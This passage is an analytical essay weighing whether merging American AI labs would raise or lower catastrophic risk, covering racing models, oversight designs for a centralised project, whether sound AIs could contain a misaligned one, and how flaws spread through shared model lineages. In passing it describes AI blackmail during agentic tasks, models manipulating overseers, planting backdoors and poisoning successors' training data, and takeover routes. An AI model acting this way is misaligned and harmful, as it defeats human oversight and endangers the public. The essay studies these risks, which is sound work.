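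In this model, the risk is higher when every team's capability is public. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety depends on the gap between them. That gap averages a third of the full capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. If enmity falls to 0.5 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

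The rule that more teams mean more danger has one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the big risks. If capability also matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one will win. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a very specific situation and advise encouraging teams to merge.

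The model supports a merger less strongly than that advice suggests. In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, and complete safety never fails, so a merged project with no foreign competitor would be perfectly safe by assumption. The model leaves out flaws that careful people miss, which opponents of a merger fear most. It also leaves out the possibility that rival projects would compete to be safer.

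Only the first AI counts in this model, whereas every lab's AI counts in the urn argument, so the two dangers can add up. As the commenter notes, racing puts more bad balls in the urn because labs cut corners, and it leads to more draws because each lab fears falling behind.

### The races a merger would leave

A merger of American labs would leave China's labs in the race. Suppose five American labs and one Chinese lab are racing, *μ* is 1 and no team knows anyone's capability. The risk of disaster then depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With six teams and an enmity of 0.3, the risk is 44 percent. If the American labs merge and the two remaining projects come to see each other's success as a catastrophe, enmity rises to 1 and the risk becomes 50 percent. If enmity stays at 0.3, the merger removes the risk altogether. These figures are only illustrations, but they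 show why the effect of a merger depends heavily on how Beijing reacts.

Forethought adds that teams inside a single project may still race one another. Two teams that want the same chips have some of the same reasons to hurry as two companies do. A director could order both to slow down, which no company can do to a competitor, but only if the director noticed the problem and wanted to fix it.

Forethought warns that if Congress funds a merger to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment may be politically harder, even if the project has a larger lead. The urn argument depends on the project being willing to stop drawing when the odds are poor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. One question it leaves for further research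 is how such a project could recognise that its own strategy is too dangerous.

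## The case that the project's design matters more than the number of projects

A merged project's ability to recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous would depend on how the government set it up. Some writers think a project's design matters more than whether the country has one project or five. Forethought leans against a merger but concludes that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement "seems much more significant" than the gap between the arrangements. A merged project could be a monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or an accountable body with real limits on its power. The rules for separate labs could catch dangerous models, or could take up safety teams' time without catching any.

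The arithmetic of the urn argument allows a project's design to matter more than the number of projects. Five labs that each carry an independent 1 percent risk of disaster are together about as dangerous as one project with a 5 percent risk. A merged project could easily be worse than five companies if it is careless and they are careful, and it could be better if the reverse is true.

The companies vary in their safety practices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest and gave three companies failing grades. xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh, and Mistral, a French company, came last. A merger would probably make the country safer if it raised every American team to the standard of the best, but not if it lowered them all to the standard of the worst.

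The project's design may also be easier to influence than the decision to merge the labs. A commenter on Forethought's post expects the president and a few close advisers to make that decision, then leave the details to lower-level officials. Those officials are easier to reach and have more time to listen to arguments.

### Several bets under one command

The Manhattan Project shows how a single organisation can guard against choosing the wrong technology by pursuing several at once. In the spring of 1942 the scientists leading the American bomb programme had five possible ways to make material for a bomb and couldn't tell which would work best. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the common form. The other two used different kinds of reactor to make plutonium. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, favoured pushing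 ahead with all five, since dropping any of them might mean dropping the fastest.

General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, built plants for two of the uranium methods at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors for plutonium at Hanford, Washington. One Oak Ridge plant used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, which separates them because the lighter atoms curve more tightly. The other pumped uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. The magnets short-circuited in late 1943 and had to go back to the factory, and engineers struggled into 1944 to make a barrier that worked. Groves then added a third plant, which used heat. By 1945 each plant was further enriching uranium from the one before, and their output went into the Hiroshima bomb.

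In 1944, scientists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, found that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that would start the chain reaction too early in their planned bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another. More reactors wouldn't have helped, because their plutonium would have had the same flaw. The project survived this common-cause failure because a small group had been working since 1943 on a different design, later used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives crushed a ball of plutonium from all sides.

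The parallel routes protected the project against the failure of any one method, but they were expensive. Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than four-fifths of the project's roughly $2 billion. The routes also did not protect against bad judgement at the top, because Groves oversaw all of them. They all sent their material to Los Alamos, where a single spy could learn about both bombs.

Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It accepted, among other risks, a small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Few outsiders were in a position to object. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional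 leaders knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death.

The comparison with AI is also limited because a failed enrichment plant produced too little uranium, whereas AI training that fails in the way people fear most produces a capable model with the wrong aims. Four parallel training runs would create four chances of that outcome, so parallel efforts suit alignment research better than training. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed, and merging teams only if one approach looks especially promising.

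### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already centralised AGI development and takes no position on whether it should. Her seven safety features mostly address a weakness of the Manhattan Project, in which one person or team could make a mistake on everyone's behalf.

She starts with how warnings reach the project's leaders. Technical staff will usually notice a dangerous capability first, and a single manager could keep it from everyone more senior. She would require reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a prepared list. The project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors would all receive them, so no one recipient could suppress a warning. Urgent messages could use something like CRITIC, a system for alerting the president to threats, which cut delivery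 times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who thought their managers were taking too much risk could take their concerns to an expert panel through a representative who kept their names secret.

A well-informed director might still refuse to stop a training run. Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line, so the director would no longer be the only person able to do it. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on when to resume. But every order to pause, including the president's, would go through one designated employee, which creates a new single point of failure. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rotating this job among senior staff and keeping whoever holds it away from the model, in case the model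 manipulates them. Having two people on duty would be a simple improvement.

The third feature is a board of civilian technical experts, which would decide whether to go ahead instead of leaving that to the director. It would vote at four kinds of checkpoint: before pre-training, after pre-training, before the project uses a model internally, and before it gives a model more access or computing power. Each time, technical staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. The Manhattan Project's nearest equivalent, the Interim Committee of 1945, could only advise the president. Four physicists advised the committee, and many of their colleagues who disagreed with them about using the bomb on Japan could do little more than write reports and petitions.

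The model behind the unilateralist's curse can be used to estimate roughly how much such a board might help. In the earlier example, a single director mistakenly goes ahead with a harmful training run 16 percent of the time. If its members made independent errors, a board of five that needed four votes would do so about 0.3 percent of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, because the members would all read the same safety case and would tend to make the same mistakes.

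The board would also depend on what the staff told it, and a safety team has reason to think well of its own methods. The fourth feature is therefore two groups that check the safety team's work. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for Afghan reconstruction, would look for ways the project's alignment techniques could fail. At each checkpoint, a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe but have no say in what to do about it. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a well-established method for making such estimates.

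The geopolitics division is meant to avoid repeating the mistake about Germany. If the people building AGI also assessed China's progress, they could exaggerate it to justify going faster. A separate office would make that assessment instead, and would write plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights and an attempted coup inside the project.

A project whose only strategy is to win a race has no alternative if winning turns out to be unsafe. The sixth feature is a programme to develop ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty to limit AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no such physical trace in a data centre, so the programme would also work on controls built into AI chips. One of the national laboratories could run the programme outside the main project, because the researchers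 wouldn't need access to the most sensitive models.

The last feature protects human oversight, which could break down across the whole project if AI systems did most of the research. If they made development 30 times as fast, reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up and board-approved red lines on how much authority AI systems may have.

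These rules might delay AGI considerably. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that a project following her rules should expect to pause. Without an American rival, the project could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing and keep to them. But if those thresholds were wrong, the country would have no others. The seven features give a project more chances to notice that its model is dangerous, but it would still have no independent model to use instead.

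### One base model, several sellers

The comments on Forethought's post develop its idea of letting many companies fine-tune and sell one project's models. They describe a "Pre-Training Project" that would train the base model and test it for catastrophic risks. It could do further training only if that work required it, including turning the model into AI research agents. More than five private companies would do the rest, including checking the safety of particular uses.

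This design would spread commercial power. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices. American companies wouldn't race to train larger base models, because only the project could train them. The design would also provide redundancy after pre-training. If one company fine-tuned its version badly, say by rewarding it for flattering users, customers could switch to another company's version. Engineers at several companies would also study the same base model and might notice a fault the project had missed.

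There would still be only one base model, one pipeline that produced it and one set of original weights. If someone in the project hid a secret loyalty in the base model, all the companies would start from a compromised model, and switching companies might not help. A thief who copied the original weights would have the starting point for every product. The project would also keep the AI research agents, and *AI 2027* suggests that a model used to build its own successors could be especially dangerous. The commenter who proposed the design says more work is needed to find out whether anyone could limit the project's power this way.

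### Sharing control between countries or with investors

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes dividing control of a single project among several governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, which borrows from Intelsat, the international consortium that built a satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it.

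The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Starting a particular training run isn't on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently do that alone as long as it followed a safety policy that members had agreed on.

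He would also use technical measures to stop the United States from seizing the project. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine parts. Someone who stole one country's part would then get nothing usable. This protection would be weaker while the model was running, because the project would have to bring the weights together to use them.

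Bostrom would rather rely on institutions that already exist. In his plan, one or more companies would develop AGI under ordinary corporate and property law, with shareholders around the world and a government that sets safety rules. He thinks such law may be more reliable than a scheme invented for AGI. The plan would also create what he calls "a kind of dual veto", because the company could decline to build something and the government could forbid it. A dangerous release would then happen only if both made a mistake or one gave in to the other.

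Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With only one, the dual veto would guard against a single point of failure in decisions, but the country would still depend on a single model lineage. He also expects that if AI advances very quickly, ordinary regulation won't keep up, and the company and the government may have to work unusually closely. Working that closely would make them more likely to share the same mistakes, so the dual veto could be weakest during rapid progress, when the country would need it most.

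Another approach keeps several labs under shared governance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a network of non-profit labs in different countries that would work together on defences against rogue AIs. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he writes that the plan "hinges on avoiding a single point of failure". The table compares the single points of failure that each design would leave.

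| Design | Base models and pipelines | Original weights | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged project with the seven features | One | One store | Technical staff at first, then the board; also the president |
| Pre-training project with several sellers | One | One store | The project, or the government above it |
| International project | One or more, depending on the contractors | Split among the founding countries | The founding countries |
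| One investor-owned company | One | One company's | The company or its government |
| Several investor-owned companies | Several | Several | Each company for its own models; the government for all |
| Network of non-profit labs | Several | Several | The labs and their shared governing body |

### Whom the checks answer to

The main objection to relying on design is that internal checks usually answer to the leaders they are meant to check. The president would probably nominate the board's members, the auditors would work for the project, and an employee who halted a training run would face the same managers the next day. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of retaliation has often kept government staff from using official dissent channels. It's also unclear whether whistleblower law protects staff who use them. She suggests changing the law to protect any employee who reasonably believes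 that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Legal protection can fail too. Her examples include inspectors general and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and that June he removed a member of the commission. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals of the inspectors general were illegal but did not reinstate them.

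Defenders of a merger can reply that separate labs have the same weakness. A company's safety team answers to its chief executive, who also worries about competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merged project could still use China as an excuse to lower its safeguards.

Defenders can also try to put some controls beyond the leaders' reach. Under MacAskill's plan, the government of Japan would hold part of the weights. Bostrom describes a system in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. A president couldn't remove such controls by dismissing an official, such as an inspector general. But the United States would have to accept the controls while it was far ahead and had little need to, and it might find a way round them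 at the data centres on its own soil.

The reply is weakest on what happens after the checks fail. With separate labs, the country would still have other models, though these would help only if they could contain the damage.

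## Could other labs contain one lab's failure?

If one lab builds a bad model, other labs' sound models protect the country only if they can usually stop it. A short calculation shows how often they would have to stop it for three labs to be safer than one.

### When one failure is fatal, and when all must fail

Let *p* be the chance that a lab fails, meaning that it builds a misaligned model able to cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it. Assume for now that labs fail independently. The chance that at least one of *n* labs fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with the unilateralist's curse. If any single failure causes a catastrophe, as in the urn argument, this is the country's total risk. If labs that haven't failed can always contain those that have, a catastrophe requires every lab to fail, and the risk is only *p*^*n*.

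Suppose there are three labs and *p* is 10 percent. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. A single project carries a 10 percent risk. Three labs carry a 27.1 percent risk if any failure is fatal, and 0.1 percent if all three must fail. Three labs could therefore carry nearly three times the risk of a merged project, or one hundredth of it.

The truth presumably lies somewhere between. Let *w* be the chance that one lab's failure is decisive even though another lab's systems are sound. Then:

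Total risk = P(all fail) + *w* × P(some but not all fail)

With three labs, the risk is 0.1 percent plus 27 percent times *w*, the chance that the sound labs fail to contain a failure. This equals the 10 percent risk from one project when *w* is about 0.37, so three labs are safer than one if the sound labs would contain a failure more than about 63 percent of the time.

This break-even value depends only slightly on how likely each lab is to fail. For three independent labs it is (1 + *p*)/3, which is 0.34 if *p* is 2 percent and 0.5 if *p* is 50 percent. The number of labs matters more. The break-even is 0.5 for two labs, whatever *p* is, and 0.24 for five labs if *p* is 10 percent. With *p* still at 10 percent, two labs are the safest number for any *w* between 0.1 and 0.5. This fits Davidson's guess that two projects are better than one or six, although he based it on concerns about races.

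The formula also applies to Davidson's comparison between five projects, two of them aligned, and a single project with a 60 percent chance of failure. The risk with five projects is *w*, so they are safer if *w* is below 0.6. But *w* is probably higher when three misaligned AIs face two aligned ones than when one misaligned AI faces four aligned ones, and using a single value for *w* ignores that difference. This matters little in the three-lab example, because nine-tenths of the mixed outcomes have one bad lab and two sound ones. It would matter more at a *p* of 50 percent, where half of the mixed outcomes have two bad labs.

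### A cause that all the labs share

Labs that use the same training method might all fail because of it. Suppose a shared cause has a 5 percent chance of making all three labs fail. If each lab's overall risk stays at 10 percent, its chance of failing for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent is about 5.3 percent. The chance that at least one lab fails is then 19.2 percent, and the chance that all three fail is 5.0 percent, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

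Correlated failures reduce both the harm and the benefit of having several labs. If *w* is 0.8, the shared cause lowers the risk from three labs to 16.4 percent, compared with 21.7 percent if they fail independently. If *w* is 0.1, it raises the risk from 2.8 percent to 6.4 percent. If the three labs always failed together, the risk would be 10 percent, the same as for one project.

The break-even falls only from 0.37 to 0.35. Correlation therefore affects how much a merger would change the risk, but has little effect on whether the merger would raise or lower it. Experiments on how often different labs' models make the same errors can help estimate the size of the change, but they can't show whether a sound model would beat a bad one.

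### Racing and foreign projects

Racing is a stronger argument for a merger. If competition raises each independent lab's chance of failure to 15 percent, and a merged project would stay at 10 percent, the break-even falls to about 0.25. The sound labs would then have to contain about three out of four failures to match the merged project. Including the shared cause as well lowers the break-even to 0.18.

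| Three labs compared with one project at 10% | Risk if any failure is fatal | Risk if all must fail | Break-even *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, *p* = 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 5% shared cause, *p* = 10% | 19.2% | 5.0% | 0.35 |
| Independent, racing raises *p* to 15% | 38.6% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| 5% shared cause, racing raises *p* to 15% | 32.0% | 5.1% | 0.18 |

The last two rows assume that a merged project wouldn't race at all. If it raced to beat China, its risk would rise and this advantage would shrink.

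A national merger also leaves foreign projects in place. If there is one foreign project, and it fails independently 10 percent of the time, the result depends on whether its AI, if sound, would protect the United States from a misaligned American one. If it would, the merged American project already has another project that could contain its failure, and keeping three American labs separate adds much less protection. The risk under a merger is then 1 percent plus 18 percent times *w*, and the value of *w* at which this equals the risk with three separate American labs drops to 0.06.

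But the foreign AI might offer no protection and still be able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. The merged project's risk is then 10 percent plus 9 percent times *w*, and the break-even is 0.39. So the assumption about foreign help changes the answer more than anything in the table. *AI 2027* suggests that protection is doubtful, since Chinese leaders in its scenario don't believe an American warning about their own AI.

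### Could defenders copy the attacker's plan?

Nobody has measured *w*, because no lab has yet had to stop another lab's AI from taking over. The best-known theoretical argument that *w* might be low comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent, split among 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 99 percent of the total. Christiano called the "if" in this argument the strategy-stealing assumption. The commenter on Forethought's post rejects it.

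The name comes from a proof about symmetrical games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move, since an extra move never hurts in such a game, and then follow that same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The first player uses the strategy itself rather than copying the opponent's moves, which would leave the copier always one move behind. Likewise, a lab's aligned AI would have to be good enough to find a plan as effective as a misaligned AI's, but the lab wouldn't need to watch the misaligned AI and imitate it.

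Suppose the assumption holds for three equal labs, so that one failed lab wins a third of the time and two failed labs win two-thirds of the time. The total risk is then the average share of labs that fail, which is 10 percent, the same as with one project. Correlation between the labs doesn't change this. A merger would change the country's risk only if the sound AIs did better or worse than their share of the labs would predict.

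Defenders of separate labs can expect them to do better because most of the world's resources lie outside the labs, and their owners would presumably side with the aligned AIs. The misaligned AI's share might then be closer to Christiano's 1 percent than to a third. But the owners would need an aligned AI to use their resources well, and they might not have one if a single merged project had failed.

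Christiano thought the assumption was roughly right, but he listed many ways it could fail. It requires, among other things, that aligned AI be competitive. In *AI 2027*, the safe replacement for Agent-4 is much less capable, and an aligned AI at that disadvantage couldn't match each of its opponent's plans.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, argued that an AI that defers to people will act on their mistakes about what serves their long-term goals, while a misaligned AI has no user to obey and can exploit those mistakes. A misaligned AI might also follow a plan too complicated for people to understand, which an AI that acts only on plans its users understand couldn't copy. Christiano answered that he had in mind AIs that serve what people would want on reflection, including staying in control and gaining resources they could use later. Such an AI wouldn't have to follow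 a user's foolish instructions, but it would need to know when the user would change their mind, and Dai thought this might conflict with letting people correct it or shut it down.

Other critics object that the game isn't symmetrical, because a misaligned AI that can kill everyone doesn't need to compete for influence. One critic thought that a group with even 0.25 percent of the world's resources would probably succeed if it tried to destroy humanity with current technology. An AI that hid its existence would have a further advantage, since the people with the rest of the resources wouldn't know they had an opponent. These critics rely on intuition about weapons as much as Christiano relies on symmetry, so *w* could still be anywhere from almost zero to almost one.

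### Where attackers have the advantage

Separate estimates for each kind of attack could narrow this range. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which analyses whether aligned AIs could stop hostile ones, gives openly speculative ratings for six domains. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them. It rates the balance in persuasion, physical defence and control of parts of the economy as unclear or dependent on circumstances.

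The same analysis proposes a "single domain theorem", which holds that if attackers can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, defences in the other domains don't matter. If a win in any of the six domains were enough, and defenders held each one 90 percent of the time, independently, they would hold all six only 53 percent of the time, which makes *w* 0.47. Even a 90 percent success rate in every domain would therefore be too low to justify three labs instead of one. If biology were the only domain where a win was enough, *w* would be just 0.1, and the three labs would be much safer.

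Aligned AIs would also have to obey the law. A hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, whereas a company's AI can't shut down a rival's system just because it looks dangerous. The company's AI would need the owner's permission or, more probably, police powers. Obeying the law also gives defenders some advantages, including public trust, legitimate money and help from the authorities. But a country that relied on separate labs to contain one another would have to decide in advance who could order an attack on another company's computers.

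A misaligned AI might also strike before it was strong enough. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a model facing replacement within months may have to act at its first chance of winning. Such an attack would be easier to stop than one by an AI that had spent years gaining power. If labs replace their models often, *w* could be lower than the contest between fully developed AIs suggests. But it could rise later, as Davidson accepted, once AIs could design world-ending weapons.

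### How close the leading labs are

A sound AI can't do much against a far more capable opponent, so the gaps between labs matter. In late 2026 they were small. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same score, 174 each. The companies' commitments to spend on computing were also similar, at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race, but *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) also placed models from Google and Meta's new Muse Wonder there.

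Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The Chinese gap matters for the calculation with a foreign project, because a merger would leave a capable foreign developer only about three months behind.

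A three-month lag may still be too long. In *AI 2027*, competitors only months behind OpenBrain can't contain Agent-4. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Parekh describes insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their own unreleased models can do, and a failure could begin with one of those models. Two labs whose public models score the same might be months apart internally without knowing it.

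Equal scores don't show that one model could contain another, either. The defender would have to notice the attack, have enough free chips to respond and have the right to act. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close. The rivals best placed to contain a failure are therefore the ones most likely to provoke it, so *p* may rise as *w* falls.

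### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, attackers and defenders with AI tools competed over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. A security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's developers knew of no way to take over a server with it and couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, so the work stalled.

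AI tools changed that when outside researchers scanned PHP with services from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August, a researcher at Calif, a security company that had also built working attacks, reported both flaws. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then had ten weeks to prepare patches. It gave them to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October.

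The secret came out slightly early because Calif posted a video of its attack by mistake and a software distributor published the fix before the agreed time. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the release. The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

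Some attackers then exploited the PHP flaws. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described at least six successful exploits recorded by one security company, and a campaign in which a suspected Chinese attacker broke into 24 firewalls. Most of those attacks came on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker had combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw, written an attack for that brand of firewall, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Investigators also found that someone had installed Anthropic's Claude Code. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a breach at a European government body that also showed signs of AI agents.

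The mass hacking that many had feared mostly did not happen, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives much of the credit to the early distribution of patches. This is some evidence that defenders can win even in a domain that favours attackers, if they find the weakness first and have a couple of months to work on it. The commenter who doubted the value of a three-month head start might have expected defenders to do worse.

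It is weak evidence about *w*, though. Whittaker also thinks the defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The attackers were people looking for access to particular networks, and they had no better AI than the defenders. A misaligned frontier model might find a flaw that nobody else could, and then there would be no ten-week warning. Patches also protect only the machines whose owners install them, and Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. The size of the danger also remains in dispute. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

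Companies and governments also defended themselves by taking hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. They could bring the sites back once they had patched them. This defense wouldn't work against every kind of attack. For example, a country facing an engineered pathogen couldn't do the same with its population.

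## How a flaw spreads through one model lineage and training pipeline

The PHP flaws were dangerous because so many websites ran the same code. A merged project's models would similarly share a lineage and training pipeline, and a flaw in one could spread to the others in several ways.

### Routes from one model to another

The simplest way for a flaw to spread is through copying, because every copy of a model has the same weights. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025 after the company added their up and down votes to its reward signals. Several products can also share one set of weights. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards against misuse, to the public.

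A flaw can also survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes some of a base model's behaviour and leaves much of the rest alone. For example, Anthropic believes that some Claude models resorted to blackmail when acting as agents because they had picked up the behaviour in pre-training and later training didn't suppress it enough.

Developers can also pass on an older model's habits by training new models on its outputs, and they can spread errors by reusing the code that scores a model's work.

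The last route is the work models do on their successors, such as writing training code or grading answers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could do serious damage. Two of them are planting backdoors in code to help later misaligned models and poisoning later models' training data, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This route matters more as models do more of the development work. An internal Anthropic model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

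### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless flaw that spread by several of these routes. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

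OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. Some of the models' outputs then became examples for later training. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

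### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Some traits pass from one model to another through data that doesn't mention them, so a company can't find them by searching its data for a word like "goblin". Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it often answers "cat" when researchers ask for its favourite animal.

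According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model picked up the teacher's preferences if the two shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that the same weights produce both the numbers a model generates and its animal preferences, so a change that makes the teacher favor cats also slightly changes its numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match those numbers tends to change in the same way.

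In a simplified version, let *d* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let *J* be a matrix showing how much each output responds to each weight. If the student starts as the base model, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *Jd*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction with *d* is |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different *J* and this result is no longer guaranteed.

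Some experiments fitted this explanation well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two families of open models, Qwen and OLMo, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a Qwen teacher that had become 97.6 percent accurate at counting letters. A student with the same base model improved at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it stayed far below the teacher's accuracy. A student from another family, Nemotron, did not improve, scoring 9.8 percent before training and 9.5 percent after.

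Other experiments found that a trait can sometimes pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, but it had never named a cat in 1,000 answers before training.

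In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which shared features matter. They used Pythia, a family of small research models whose versions differ only in random starting weights, the order of training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table shows how many students liked the chosen animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

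| How teacher and student differ | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. The table overstates transfer in the weaker cases because its medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls.

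If all of a merged project's models descend from one base, they are in the top row. The Pythia results suggest that starting a second line from new random weights would block most of this kind of inheritance, even if both lines used the same data. It wouldn't block all of it, because other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

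Filtering for suspicious words would help less. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists of numbers that matched only how often the Pythia teacher used each number, and these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer. Nobody reading them would notice anything unusual, although a statistical comparison with an ordinary model's numbers might reveal a difference.

### Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents

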